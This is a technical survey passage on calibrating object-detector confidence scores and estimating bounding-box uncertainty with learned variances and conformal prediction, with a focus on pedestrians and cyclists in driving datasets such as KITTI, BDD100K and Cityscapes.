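Almost every detector gives its boxes a confidence score, so this is the uncertainty estimate a planner is most likely to have. The planner can treat it as a probability only if it is calibrated, so that 70% of the boxes scored 0.7 are correct. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, set a stricter condition, which has to hold for every class, for boxes of every size and in every part of the image:

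P(match | score = s, class = c, box = b) = s

Here b is the position, width and height of the box. The probability on the left is a precision, so it covers only boxes that the detector drew, not the people it missed.

### Calibration error and the effect of pooling

To measure calibration, researchers sort the boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its precision. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes:

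D-ECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |precision_j − average score_j|

where n_j is the number of boxes in bin j and N is the total. If the calculation mixes classes, errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a bin with an average score of 0.70 contains 900 car boxes and 100 pedestrian boxes.

| Boxes | Number | Correct | Precision | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 900 | 648 | 72% | 2 points too low |
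| Pedestrians | 100 | 52 | 52% | 18 points too high |
| Together | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | None |

The mixed bin adds nothing to the D-ECE, although its pedestrian scores are 18 points too high. Averaging the two classes' errors reveals only part of this problem. The average is 3.6 points if each class is weighted by its number of boxes, and 10 points if both are weighted equally. An engineer would see the full 18 points only if the pedestrian error were reported separately.

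Bins with many boxes also dominate the D-ECE. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2021) therefore considers it less informative for safety than the average calibration error, which weights every bin equally, or the maximum calibration error, the gap in the worst bin. The fullest bins are often those with scores near zero. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, counted 86 boxes per image from one detector on COCO, where an image has about 7 objects. When they added useless boxes with a score of zero, the measured calibration improved.

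Researchers usually avoid this problem by discarding boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.3. The choice of threshold can change which detector looks best. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) compared five detectors and found that RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7.

A threshold of 0.3 also removes the very low scores on which a decision to brake can depend. An error of one or two percentage points in those scores can change the decision, but it would barely affect the D-ECE even if the calculation included them. A low D-ECE is therefore little evidence that the scores are accurate enough for braking decisions.

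### How the overlap threshold changes the error

A box counts as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled box reaches a set limit. With a stricter limit, fewer boxes count as correct but their scores stay the same, so the detector looks more overconfident. Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues measured the D-ECE of three detectors at two IoU limits in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2022). The figures are averages over all classes, weighted by the number of boxes.

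| Detector and images | IoU limit 0.50 | IoU limit 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Cityscapes | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 17.8% | 29.7% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 10.1% | 17.5% |

For distant pedestrians, some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from boxes that are on a real person but slightly out of place.

Oksuz and colleagues argue that the score should also reflect how well the box fits. Their localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) for one class is

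LaECE = Σ (n_j / N) × |average score_j − precision_j × average IoU_j|

where the average IoU covers only the correct boxes in the bin. They use 25 bins and take the mean over all classes, so that common classes do not dominate.

The two measures can require opposite corrections. Suppose 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.80 are correct, with an average IoU of 0.80. The score is 10 points too low by the D-ECE but 8 points too high by the LaECE, for which it should be 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. Kuzucu and colleagues found a similar conflict with Deformable DETR, a detection transformer, on COCO. Correcting its scores for the D-ECE reduced that error from 12.8% to 0.9% but raised the LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%.

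In the LaECE, raising the IoU limit lowers precision but raises the average IoU of the boxes that still pass, which partly offsets the loss. The limit also creates a sharp cutoff. The box that is 4 pixels off a pedestrian 50 metres away has an IoU of 0.43, so at a limit of 0.5 its ideal score is zero by either measure. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore propose LaECE0, which has no limit. Under this measure, the average score should equal the average IoU, with a false detection counted as an IoU of zero, so the ideal score for the pedestrian's box is 0.43.

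They advise against averaging the D-ECE over several IoU thresholds. A box with an IoU of 0.60 counts as correct at a threshold of 0.50 but incorrect at 0.75, so its ideal score is 1 at the first threshold and 0 at the second. For any score s, the average error over the two thresholds is ((1 − s) + s)/2 = 1/2.

To decide whether to brake, a planner needs the probability that a person is there, which none of these ideal scores gives. If a person is certainly there, that probability is 1, even when the box has an IoU of 0.43. For braking, it makes more sense to calibrate the score with a lenient matching rule and state the position uncertainty separately. *Query2Uncertainty* avoids the overlap test by calculating both errors for three-dimensional boxes with the centre-distance rule from nuScenes.

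*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) addresses the problem in infrared drone images, where people can be so small that IoU is of little use. It trains the detector's scores against a similarity measure that falls more gradually than IoU as boxes move apart. The paper treats IoU as stable for cameras on vehicles, which seems too optimistic for distant pedestrians.

### How engineers correct scores

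Engineers usually correct the scores after training. They run the detector on labelled images it has not trained on, compare the scores with how often the detections are correct, and fit a function that converts each score into a corrected one.

Temperature scaling uses a single number, T. It converts the score s to log-odds, divides by T, and converts the result back:

z = ln(s / (1 − s))

new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

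Temperature scaling moves all scores toward 0.5 or all scores away from it, so it cannot correct a detector whose scores are too high at every level. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.75, but 0.30 rises to 0.40. Platt scaling, or logistic calibration, can correct such a detector because it replaces z / T with a × z + b. With a = 1 and b = −1, 0.90 falls to 0.77 and 0.30 to 0.14.

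Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, without assuming a particular formula. Suppose equal numbers of boxes have scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 40%, 55% and 50% of them, respectively, are correct. The last two percentages are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and assigns 0.525 to both groups.

Histogram binning, a simpler method still, replaces every score in a bin with the precision observed in that bin. With separate bins for each class, the cars in the earlier example would get a score of 0.72 and the pedestrians 0.52. An engineer can divide the bins further by box size or position.

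Kuzucu and colleagues compared several of these methods on Cityscapes, again with Deformable DETR. The detector's LaECE0 was 20.3% without correction and 20.9% with one temperature for all classes. Fitting a temperature for each class and leaving out the lowest-scoring boxes reduced it to 12.7%. With the same changes, Platt scaling reached 9.6% and isotonic regression 9.0%.

Some researchers instead add a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. On COCO, one such method, Cal-DETR, had a D-ECE of 8.7%, compared with 12.8% for the ordinary detector and 1.3% after isotonic regression. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted the isotonic correction on images from a different collection, D-ECE rose to 14.2%, worse than with no correction. The correction therefore has to be fitted on images like those the detector will process.

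Training settings can also affect calibration more than a special loss does. Earlier studies had trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes with settings meant for the much larger COCO. Training it four times as long, on larger images, reduced its D-ECE from 13.8% to 2.9%. Trained this way, the same design had a LaECE0 of 20.3%, so a detector can be well calibrated by one measure and poorly calibrated by another.

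The correction also has to apply to the detector's final output. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that Faster R-CNN's class scores were too low before post-processing and too high after it. One likely reason is that non-maximum suppression keeps the highest of several noisy scores for the same object.

### Errors that depend on position and shape

A correction based only on the score treats a small box at the edge of the image like a large one in the middle. In a 2020 study, Küppers and colleagues tested whether this matters by binning COCO detections by score, width and height and calculating the D-ECE over those bins. The table gives the best result for each type of correction, with an IoU threshold of 0.6.

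| Detector | No correction | Correction by score | Correction by score, width and height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 18.3% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| R-FCN | 10.5% | 4.3% | 3.4% |
| SSD | 11.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

For SSD, an early one-stage detector, the ordinary D-ECE was misleading. After correction by score alone, it was only 1.3%, but the error across box shapes had hardly changed. The scores were probably too high for some shapes and too low for others, and these errors cancelled out in the ordinary D-ECE.

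R-FCN's calibration error also grew toward the edges of the image. In an artificial example with the same pattern, Küppers and colleagues showed that applying one correction to the whole image can reduce the average error while making the scores in the middle of the image worse.

The 2022 study found the same pattern for pedestrians in driving images. Küppers and colleagues used Mask R-CNN on Cityscapes, fitted the score corrections on images from Münster and Lindau, and tested them on images from Frankfurt. The pedestrian scores were too high at every level, and the error increased toward the sides of the image. Logistic calibration using only the score removed much of this error, and a version that also used the position and shape of the box reduced it further. In one image, this version gave clearly different scores to two riders whose original scores were similar.

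Küppers and colleagues show the pedestrian results only in diagrams. They give numbers only for the average over all classes, where logistic calibration by score reduced the D-ECE from 10.8% to 3.3%. The three cities provided only 500 images, so the pattern for pedestrians is clearer than the exact size of the effect.

Errors near the sides of the image matter because people often enter it there. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image 1,920 pixels wide, someone 10 metres ahead and 9.6 metres to the side appears at the edge. A cyclist coming out of a side street might be in that position. The edge cuts off part of some people, which may explain some of the error, though the study did not test this.

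### Why bias by box size lowers average precision

Average precision depends on the order of the scores, not on their values. If an engineer halves every pedestrian score, the average precision for pedestrians stays the same. Benchmarks also calculate it separately for each class, so a detector isn't penalized if its pedestrian scores are 18 points too high and its car scores are about right. A bias that varies within a class can affect average precision because it can change the order.

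Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021), in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector*, proved that the expected average precision is highest when the boxes are in order of their true probability of being correct. For N boxes and G real objects,

expected AP = (1/G) × Σ P_i × (1 + P_1 + … + P_(i−1)) / i

where P_i is the probability that the box in position i is correct. Suppose there are two pedestrians and two boxes, one with a 90% chance of being correct and the other with a 50% chance. The expected average precision is 0.69 if the better box comes first and 0.59 if it comes second.

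When confidence scores are biased by box size, the detector can rank boxes in the wrong order. If 50% of small boxes scored 0.60 are correct and 70% of large boxes scored 0.55 are correct, the detector ranks the less reliable boxes higher. Correcting the scores separately for each size group would fix the order. The proof assumes that one box's chance of being correct does not depend on the others. This is not quite true when two boxes could match the same person, since only one of them can count as correct. Apart from this assumption, the argument does not depend on the type of detector.

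In their first experiment, Gilg and colleagues divided the COCO detections of CenterNet, a one-stage detector, by class and into three size groups, then applied histogram binning with seven score bins per group. Mean average precision fell from 40.1% to 35.7%, which seemed to contradict the proof.

Plain histogram binning gives every box in a bin the same score, so it loses the useful ranking of boxes within each bin. Some bins also contained very few boxes or none, as with small people at scores above 0.86. Gilg and colleagues repaired the method in four steps.

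| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No correction | 40.1% |
| Plain histogram binning | 35.7% |
| With straight lines between the bin centres | 37.5% |
| With fixed end points at 0 and 1 | 37.8% |
| With equal numbers of boxes in each bin | 39.8% |
| With each point placed at the bin's average score | 40.4% |

The final gain of 0.3 points supports the proof but is small. In tests of nine detectors, the largest gain on COCO's official test images was 0.6 points, and the two-stage detectors gained nothing. Larger models generally gained less. These figures are for the 80 everyday classes in COCO, not for driving, although Gilg and colleagues found a bias by box size for the class "person".

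Average precision may gain little even when the scores were far from right. *Beyond Classification* (2023) compared RetinaNet with another detector, FCOS, and found the same average precision on medium-sized objects but better calibration for FCOS. On small objects, the two detectors had similar calibration errors.

### What each split costs in data

Dividing the boxes by class, size and position reveals more errors, but it leaves fewer boxes in each bin. Suppose a bin contains 50 cyclist boxes with a score of 0.70, and the detector is perfectly calibrated. The standard error of the observed precision is

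√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50) = 0.065

so the observed precision will usually be anywhere between 57% and 83%. An engineer who replaced 0.70 with the observed value could easily make the score worse. The table shows how the problem shrinks with more boxes.

| Boxes in the bin | 95% margin | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | ±32 points | 13 points |
| 50 | ±13 points | 5 points |
| 300 | ±5 points | 2 points |
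| 1,000 | ±3 points | 1 point |

The last column matters when comparing classes. The D-ECE adds up gaps regardless of direction, so random errors do not cancel between bins. Cyclists can therefore appear less well calibrated than cars simply because there are fewer of them. Küppers and colleagues ignored bins with fewer than 8 boxes, but the gap measured in a bin of 8 is still mostly noise.

Fifty boxes in a bin are usually enough to reveal a calibration error of 18 percentage points, but not one of 5. Dividing ten score bins by three box sizes, three image regions, and day or night gives 180 bins. To put 300 cyclist boxes in each, an engineer would need 54,000 boxes, spread evenly across the bins, which is 33 times the number of labelled cyclists in KITTI's training images.

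Box counts from video understate the shortage of data. At 20 frames a second, a cyclist visible for five seconds produces 100 boxes of the same person in almost the same light. A margin of error calculated as if the boxes were independent would be much too narrow, so the engineer should count cyclists or separate encounters as well as boxes.

Calibrating with a formula takes less data than calibrating with a grid of bins because there are fewer parameters to fit. Küppers and colleagues' simplest logistic method uses 6 parameters to correct for score and the box's horizontal and vertical position, width and height. A version that allows for interactions between these properties uses 61, while histogram binning with only three bins per property uses 243. In the 2020 tests that used all five properties, the 61-parameter version left calibration errors of 4.9% for Faster R-CNN and 5.1% for SSD,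 compared with 5.7% and 7.7% for histogram binning. A formula may still correct scores poorly if the true error varies in a way it cannot represent.

With limited data, it is sensible to start by fitting a separate two-parameter Platt correction for pedestrians and for cyclists, then add box size. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) instead fits one correction for all classes in each dataset, for simplicity, and finds that it clearly improves the scores. But on KITTI, where cars far outnumber cyclists, a shared correction will mostly reflect cars.

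### Recent detectors and bad weather

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several kinds of detector in clear and bad weather. YOLO models had consistently low calibration errors in both. Two-stage detectors had larger errors outside the conditions they were trained in, and the DETR transformer had the largest.

This ranking may not apply to every transformer or two-stage detector. In Kuzucu and colleagues' COCO tests, the LaECE0 of three DETR-type detectors ranged from 12.7% to 34.4% before correction, and Faster R-CNN's was 27.0%. After correction with isotonic regression, all 14 detectors were between 6.7% and 8.9%. A detector's initial calibration therefore matters less if engineers have suitable data to correct it, which they may not have for unfamiliar weather.

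*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in new surroundings, notes that a change in conditions can make confidence scores too high or too low, and that the error can differ by class, object size and image region. A correction that works for pedestrians by day may therefore fail for cyclists at night.

Results in fog show the benefits and limits of recalibration. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted an isotonic correction on ordinary Cityscapes images and tested it on three versions of the data. Their overall detection error combines misses, false detections and badly fitting boxes. Lower values are better in every column.

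| Test images | LaECE0 before | LaECE0 after | Detection error before | Detection error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.3% | 9.0% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| With artificial fog | 18.5% | 10.0% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| With noise, blur and other damage | 21.4% | 16.4% | 80.2% | 80.5% |

The correction worked almost as well in fog as in clear weather, but the detector still performed much worse in fog. With noise and blur, the scores themselves remained much less reliable. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that such studies choose their score thresholds once, on images from familiar conditions, and so cannot guarantee a miss rate in new conditions.

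Oksuz and colleagues found a similar benefit on real images, with detectors trained on nuImages and tested on BDD100K. A linear correction reduced Faster R-CNN's LaECE from 26.5% to 9.8%, again without improving its detection error.

Both sets of driving results are averages over classes, and Cityscapes has eight classes of separately labelled objects, including trains and buses. An average error of 9% could mean 9% for every class, or 30% for riders and 6% for the other seven. Küppers and colleagues' diagrams for Cityscapes pedestrians and Gilg and colleagues' curves for people in COCO are more specific, but a calibration error for cyclists alone is hard to find in this literature. An engineer who needs one will probably have to measure it on their own detector.

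## Uncertainty of the box edges: learned variances and conformal intervals

To leave enough room around a person, a planner needs estimates of both how likely a box is to be correct and how far off each edge could be. Engineers can train the network to predict its own error, or measure its errors on labelled images and add a margin based on them. Some recent work combines the two.

### Learning a variance for each coordinate

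Loss attenuation is a common way to train a detector to predict its own error. For each box coordinate, the network returns a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single number. If the labelled value is x, the loss is

L = (x − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. It works much like the loss Bertoni and colleagues used for distance. Over many similar examples, the loss here is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error, so the network learns which kinds of image patch lead to large errors.

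The name comes from the division by σ², which weakens the influence of uncertain examples. A box with a standard deviation σ of 4 pixels affects the predicted position only a sixteenth as much as a box with the same error and a σ of 1 pixel. This limits the damage from blurred images and bad labels, but training also does less to improve the boxes of people who are hard to locate, such as distant or half-hidden cyclists.

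The learned variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty, so a type of bicycle missing from the training images could get a badly placed box and a small variance. Methods for epistemic uncertainty, such as ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, compare several predictions for the same image, which takes more computation.

Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, added loss attenuation to EfficientDet, a one-stage detector, so that it also predicts a variance for each box coordinate. This added only 2,327 parameters to a network of 3.9 million. It had almost no effect on accuracy, with average precision rising from 72.8% to 73.3% on KITTI and falling from 24.7% to 24.4% on BDD100K.

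The variances must be converted to pixels because EfficientDet predicts a box relative to a template. The box's width is the template's width times the exponential of the network's output. If the template is 10 pixels wide and the output has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the box's width has a mean of 10 × exp(0.3²/2), or 10.5 pixels, and a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels. Kassem Sbeyti's team calculated this conversion exactly. The earlier approach was to draw random samples from the predicted distribution and convert each one. With 30 samples, average precision on KITTI fell to 68.6%, and using more samples made the detector up to five times slower.

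The network also treats the centre, width and height of the box as independent, which fits partly hidden people poorly. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the top edge of the box is easy to place and the bottom edge is not. But with an independent centre and height, both edges have the same variance:

variance of either edge = variance of centre + (variance of height) / 4

The stated uncertainty is then probably too high at the head and too low at the feet, where an error can also distort the distance estimate.

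### Stated and observed errors

If the errors follow a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation, the interval from μ − σ to μ + σ contains the true value 68% of the time. In Kassem Sbeyti's tests, it contained the true value 99% of the time on both KITTI and BDD100K. In a normal distribution, 99% of values lie within 2.6 standard deviations of the mean, so the stated standard deviations were roughly 2.6 times too large. A planner that used them directly would leave far more room than necessary and might find no way past a cyclist on a narrow road.

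Another detector's learned variances were too small. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, tested GaussianYOLO, a version of YOLOv3 with loss attenuation, on COCO. Its intervals were meant to contain all four edges for 90% of objects but did so for only 8%. An ensemble of five detectors reached 21%. An engineer therefore has to measure each detector to know whether its learned variances are too large or too small.

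Even badly calibrated variances can show which boxes are less reliable. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues found that σ rose as objects became smaller in the image, more hidden or less clear. Excluding traffic lights and signs, the average uncertainty on BDD100K was 34% lower for visible objects than for partly hidden ones. Uncertainty was also higher for false detections and for boxes that overlapped little with their labels. These comparisons mostly mix all classes, so part of the pattern could come from differences between classes, such as cars and pedestrians, and it might be weaker among pedestrians alone.

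### Calibrating relative to the size of the box

Engineers can use held-out images to correct the variances, much as they correct confidence scores. The simplest method multiplies every σ by the same factor. Isotonic regression can instead map the predicted uncertainty to the observed error. The table shows the calibration error that Kassem Sbeyti's team measured. This error compares the share of true values that the intervals should contain with the share they do contain.

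| Correction | KITTI | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.323 |
| One factor, fitted with the likelihood loss | 0.194 | 0.217 |
| One factor, fitted to the size of the errors | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Isotonic regression, in pixels | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| Isotonic regression, relative to box size | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| The same, for each class and coordinate | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The team fitted these corrections on the validation images and mentions no separate test set, so the errors on new images may be larger. For the per-class corrections, it also used each object's true class, which is unavailable on the road.

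The same error in pixels matters more for a narrow box, as in the overlap test, and more for a distant person than for a near one. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 4 pixels corresponds to 20 centimetres at 50 metres and 4 centimetres at 10 metres. Dividing the error by the box width corrects for distance, because 20% of a half-metre-wide pedestrian's width is 10 centimetres at any distance.

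A correction fitted in pixels mostly reflects large objects, because isotonic regression minimises squared differences. Suppose the corrected uncertainty is 50% too high for both a nearby bus with a typical error of 10 pixels and a distant pedestrian with a typical error of 1 pixel. The bus adds 25 to the sum of squares, while the pedestrian adds 0.25. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues therefore divided both the predicted uncertainty and the error by the object's width or height before fitting.

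Compared with calibration in pixels, this reduced the calibration error by a further factor of six for small objects, two for medium objects and three for large ones. "Small" means a box with an area of less than 1,024 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that includes any adult pedestrian more than about 29 metres away.

Occasional large errors can remain even when the calibration error is low. On BDD100K, the most finely divided correction had the lowest calibration error but raised the average likelihood loss from 3.69 to 4.23. This loss rises sharply when an error is much larger than the predicted σ. For an error of 10 pixels, it is 2.8 if σ is 10 and 13.2 if σ is 2. The correction reduced most of the predicted uncertainties and probably left a few badly placed boxes with a small σ. On KITTI, the same correction lowered the loss from 3.22 to 2.69.

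### Split conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction does not assume that errors follow a normal distribution. Its usual form, split conformal prediction, needs a trained detector and a set of labelled calibration images that were not part of the training data. To build a 90% interval for the left edge of pedestrian boxes, an engineer does the following:

1. Run the detector on the calibration images and match its boxes with the labelled pedestrians.
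2. Measure how many pixels the left edge is off in each match, ignoring the direction.
3. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted error rate, here 0.1. Call this error q.
5. For each new pedestrian box, report the interval from q pixels left of the predicted edge to q pixels right of it.

With 99 matched pedestrians, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error, q, is 3 pixels, every new left edge gets an interval of plus or minus 3 pixels. If the next pedestrian comes from the same conditions as the first 99, the error for that pedestrian is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than q. This holds for any detector, because a poor detector has larger errors and so gets wider intervals.

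The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, as de Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) note in *Object Detection with Probabilistic Guarantees*, which applies the method to pedestrians. For a single calibration set of 99 pedestrians, the actual coverage will usually be between about 84% and 95%. Timans and colleagues give a range of 88% to 92% for 1,000 examples and 89.5% to 90.5% for 10,000.

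Mixing classes can hide poor coverage for the rarer ones, just as it can hide errors in their confidence scores. Class-conditional conformal prediction repeats the procedure for each class, so pedestrians get their own q and their own 90% coverage guarantee. An engineer can also set a different coverage target for each class, such as 99% for cyclists and 90% for trucks.

### Four edges and at least 39 cyclists

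If each of a box's four edges has a 90% interval, all four edges may fall inside their intervals for as few as 60% of boxes. This worst case occurs when no box has more than one edge outside its interval. If the errors were independent, the share would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

For 90% coverage of the whole box, the Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate of 10% by four, so each edge gets 2.5%. For each edge, q is then the error at position (n + 1) × 0.975, rounded up, in the sorted list of n errors. With 30 cyclists, that is position 31, but there are only 30 errors, so only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee. A finite interval requires at least 39 cyclists. With exactly 39, q is the largest error, so one bad label can determine the margin for every cyclist the car meets.

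A finite interval requires at least 4/α − 1 examples of a class, where α is the accepted error rate for the whole box. This minimum grows quickly as the required coverage increases.

| Coverage of the whole box | Error rate per edge | Minimum examples of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 39 |
| 95% | 1.25% | 79 |
| 99% | 0.25% | 399 |
| 99.9% | 0.025% | 3,999 |

Setting aside a fifth of KITTI's 1,627 labelled cyclists for calibration would provide about 325 examples, too few for 99% coverage even if the detector found them all. Successive video frames of one cyclist also do not count as separate calibration examples.

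Other corrections need fewer examples. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) tested one on railway signals in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*. It uses only the largest of an object's four edge errors. This leaves one error per object, so the engineer does not have to divide α, and nine examples are enough for a finite interval at 90%. With 30 cyclists, q is the 28th smallest of these errors. But the interval is not very dependable, because the actual coverage for a particular set of 30 could easily be anywhere from 78% to 98%.

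The Bonferroni correction also makes the intervals wider than necessary when the edges tend to be wrong together. On COCO, Timans and colleagues' fixed-width intervals with this correction covered 94% of objects when the target was about 90%. They preferred max-rank, which ranks the objects' errors separately for each edge, keeps each object's worst rank, and calibrates on that. Using ranks stops an edge with generally larger errors from determining the margin for the others. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Cyusa Mukama, 2024) uses a statistical function called a copula to model how the four errors vary together. This makes the intervals tighter, but the engineer has to estimate the relationship from the same limited calibration data.

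### Margins that contain the whole pedestrian

A slightly oversized box is usually better for avoiding collisions than one that cuts off an arm. De Grancey's team therefore used conformal prediction to enlarge each pedestrian box so that it would contain the whole labelled box with a chosen probability. Engineers can also use this method to set the margin for the containment test that *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* proposed in place of overlap.

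*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* compared margins for single edges, whole boxes and whole images, and concluded that the first two suited pedestrians better. One likely reason is that an image can contain many pedestrians. If a guarantee covers the whole image, one badly placed box in a crowd counts as a failure, so the margins have to be wide enough for the worst box.

The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a fraction of the box's size. A margin of 5 pixels on each side of an adult's box corresponds to 25 centimetres at 50 metres, but only 5 centimetres at 10 metres. A margin of 20% of the box's width on each side corresponds to 10 centimetres at both distances, which seems more sensible for pedestrians. But it also gives a person with outstretched arms a wider margin than someone standing sideways at the same distance, even though the person standing sideways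 is harder to detect.

A margin at the bottom of the box also changes the distance estimate, usually in the safe direction. If a system locates a person by their feet, with the camera 1.4 metres above a flat road, moving the bottom edge down by 5 pixels reduces the estimate from 50 metres to 42.

### Coverage by class and object size

Timans and colleagues tested three kinds of interval on people, bicycles, motorcycles, cars, buses and trucks. The simplest has a fixed width for each class. In the second, extra parts of the network predict the 5% and 95% quantiles for each edge, and the conformal step then widens or narrows the range between them. When the network learns the 95% quantile, the training loss penalizes a value that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The third uses five detectors and gives wider intervals where their predictions differ more.

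On BDD100K, coverage reached the 90% target for every class. The table shows the Bonferroni-corrected results by object size, averaged over the six classes.

| Interval | All sizes | Small | Medium | Large | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 76.6% | 51 pixels |
| Predicted quantiles | 90.9% | 97.8% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 52 pixels |
| Scaled by five detectors | 90.8% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 64 pixels |

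The fixed-width intervals met the overall coverage target, covering almost every small object but missing nearly a quarter of the large ones. Large objects occupy more than 9,216 pixels, which corresponds to an adult within about 10 metres. If people follow the same pattern, coverage would be worst for those closest to the car.

This may be less dangerous than it looks. An average interval width of 51 pixels allows an error of about 26 pixels either way, or 26 centimetres at 10 metres and 1.3 metres at 50 metres. For the distant pedestrian, coverage is nearly complete, but the interval is too wide to help much in determining whether the person is on the kerb or in the lane. Intervals for people alone are probably narrower than this average, which includes buses and trucks.

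Scaling the intervals with an ensemble of five detectors made coverage more even across object sizes, but it was lowest for small objects, at 87.4%. In BDD100K, 29% of people are small by this definition, 61% are medium and 10% are large, so the results for small and medium objects matter most for pedestrians.

The results do not include a coverage figure for cyclists. Timans and colleagues used detectors trained on COCO, which has no class for riders, so they merged riders with pedestrians in one "person" class and kept bicycles separate. An interval that works for this merged class could still fail for riders, even though BDD100K has plenty of examples, with 96,929 labelled people and 7,124 bicycles. The COCO images they used contain only 314 bicycles, about 157 of which were used for calibration. With so few examples and the Bonferroni correction, the third-largest error determines the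 margin.

### Intervals scaled by the learned variance

An engineer can get intervals of varying width from a single detector by using its learned variance in the conformal procedure. The engineer divides each pixel error by its predicted σ, sorts the results, and takes q from that list. The interval for a new edge is μ plus or minus q × σ. If q is 2, an edge of a clearly visible pedestrian with a σ of 1.5 pixels gets a margin of 3 pixels on each side, and an edge of a half-hidden one with a σ of 4 pixels gets 8.

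Conformal intervals do not require the stated variances to be calibrated. If every σ is 2.6 times too large, q comes out 2.6 times smaller and the intervals stay the same. But σ should be larger for the boxes with larger errors.

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* compared fixed and scaled intervals, using EfficientDet with loss attenuation. It tested them on KITTI, BDD100K and CODA (a collection of unusual road scenes), randomly splitting each dataset 100 times into 80% for calibration and 20% for testing. The overlap in the table is the average intersection over union between the labelled box and the outer limit of the intervals, so higher values mean tighter margins.

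| | KITTI | BDD100K | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, fixed | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| Coverage, scaled | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Overlap, fixed | 75.0% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Overlap, scaled | 80.4% | 46.2% | 50.6% |

The error rate of 0.1 in this experiment applies to each of the box's four coordinates, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 60%. Actual coverage was higher because the four errors tend to occur together, but in most of these tests, more than a quarter of the boxes had an edge outside its interval. These coverage figures are therefore not comparable with Timans and colleagues' 90%.

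Scaling gave tighter margins on all three datasets but lowered coverage by 2 or 3 percentage points. Calibrating the variances beforehand increased overlap by at most about 0.6 points, as expected if q already corrects their general level.

The study also calibrated each class separately, assuming that the detector always knew the right class. Coverage was 69% to 74%, but these averages weight each class by how common it is, so they mostly describe cars. Fewer than 5% of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists labelled in KITTI are cyclists. If coverage were 30% for cyclists and 72% for the other classes, the weighted average would still be about 70%.

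The calibration set probably contained few cyclists, too. The KITTI experiment used 1,589 detections, about 1,270 of them for calibration. If cyclists were as common among the calibration detections as among the labels, there were about 60. That is enough for a finite interval, but far fewer than the recommendation cited in the study of about 1,000 per class for stable results. The study does not report coverage separately for pedestrians or cyclists.

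### When the class is also uncertain

When each class has its own interval, a detector on the road may choose the wrong class and therefore the wrong interval. Timans and colleagues address this by first building a label set, a list of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, in their case 99%.

The procedure resembles the one for edges. For every labelled cyclist in the calibration images, the engineer records the detector's probability for "cyclist". The conformal step then sets a threshold that keeps, for example, 99% of cyclists. If that threshold is 0.04, any new box with a probability of at least 0.04 for "cyclist" has that class in its label set. Each class has its own threshold. For each edge, the system then uses the widest interval of any class in the set. With 99% for the label and 90% for the box, the combined guarantee is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%.

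That multiplication assumes that label errors and position errors are independent. Darkness or a parked car can cause both, so they probably occur together more often than they would by chance. The combined coverage would then be higher than 89%, because the errors fall on fewer boxes.

A label set may help a planner even without the intervals. If it contains both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", the planner can prepare for both kinds of movement, whereas Uber's software in Tempe relied on one class at a time. But a 99% label set needs at least 99 calibration examples of each class, so rare road users are again the hardest to include.

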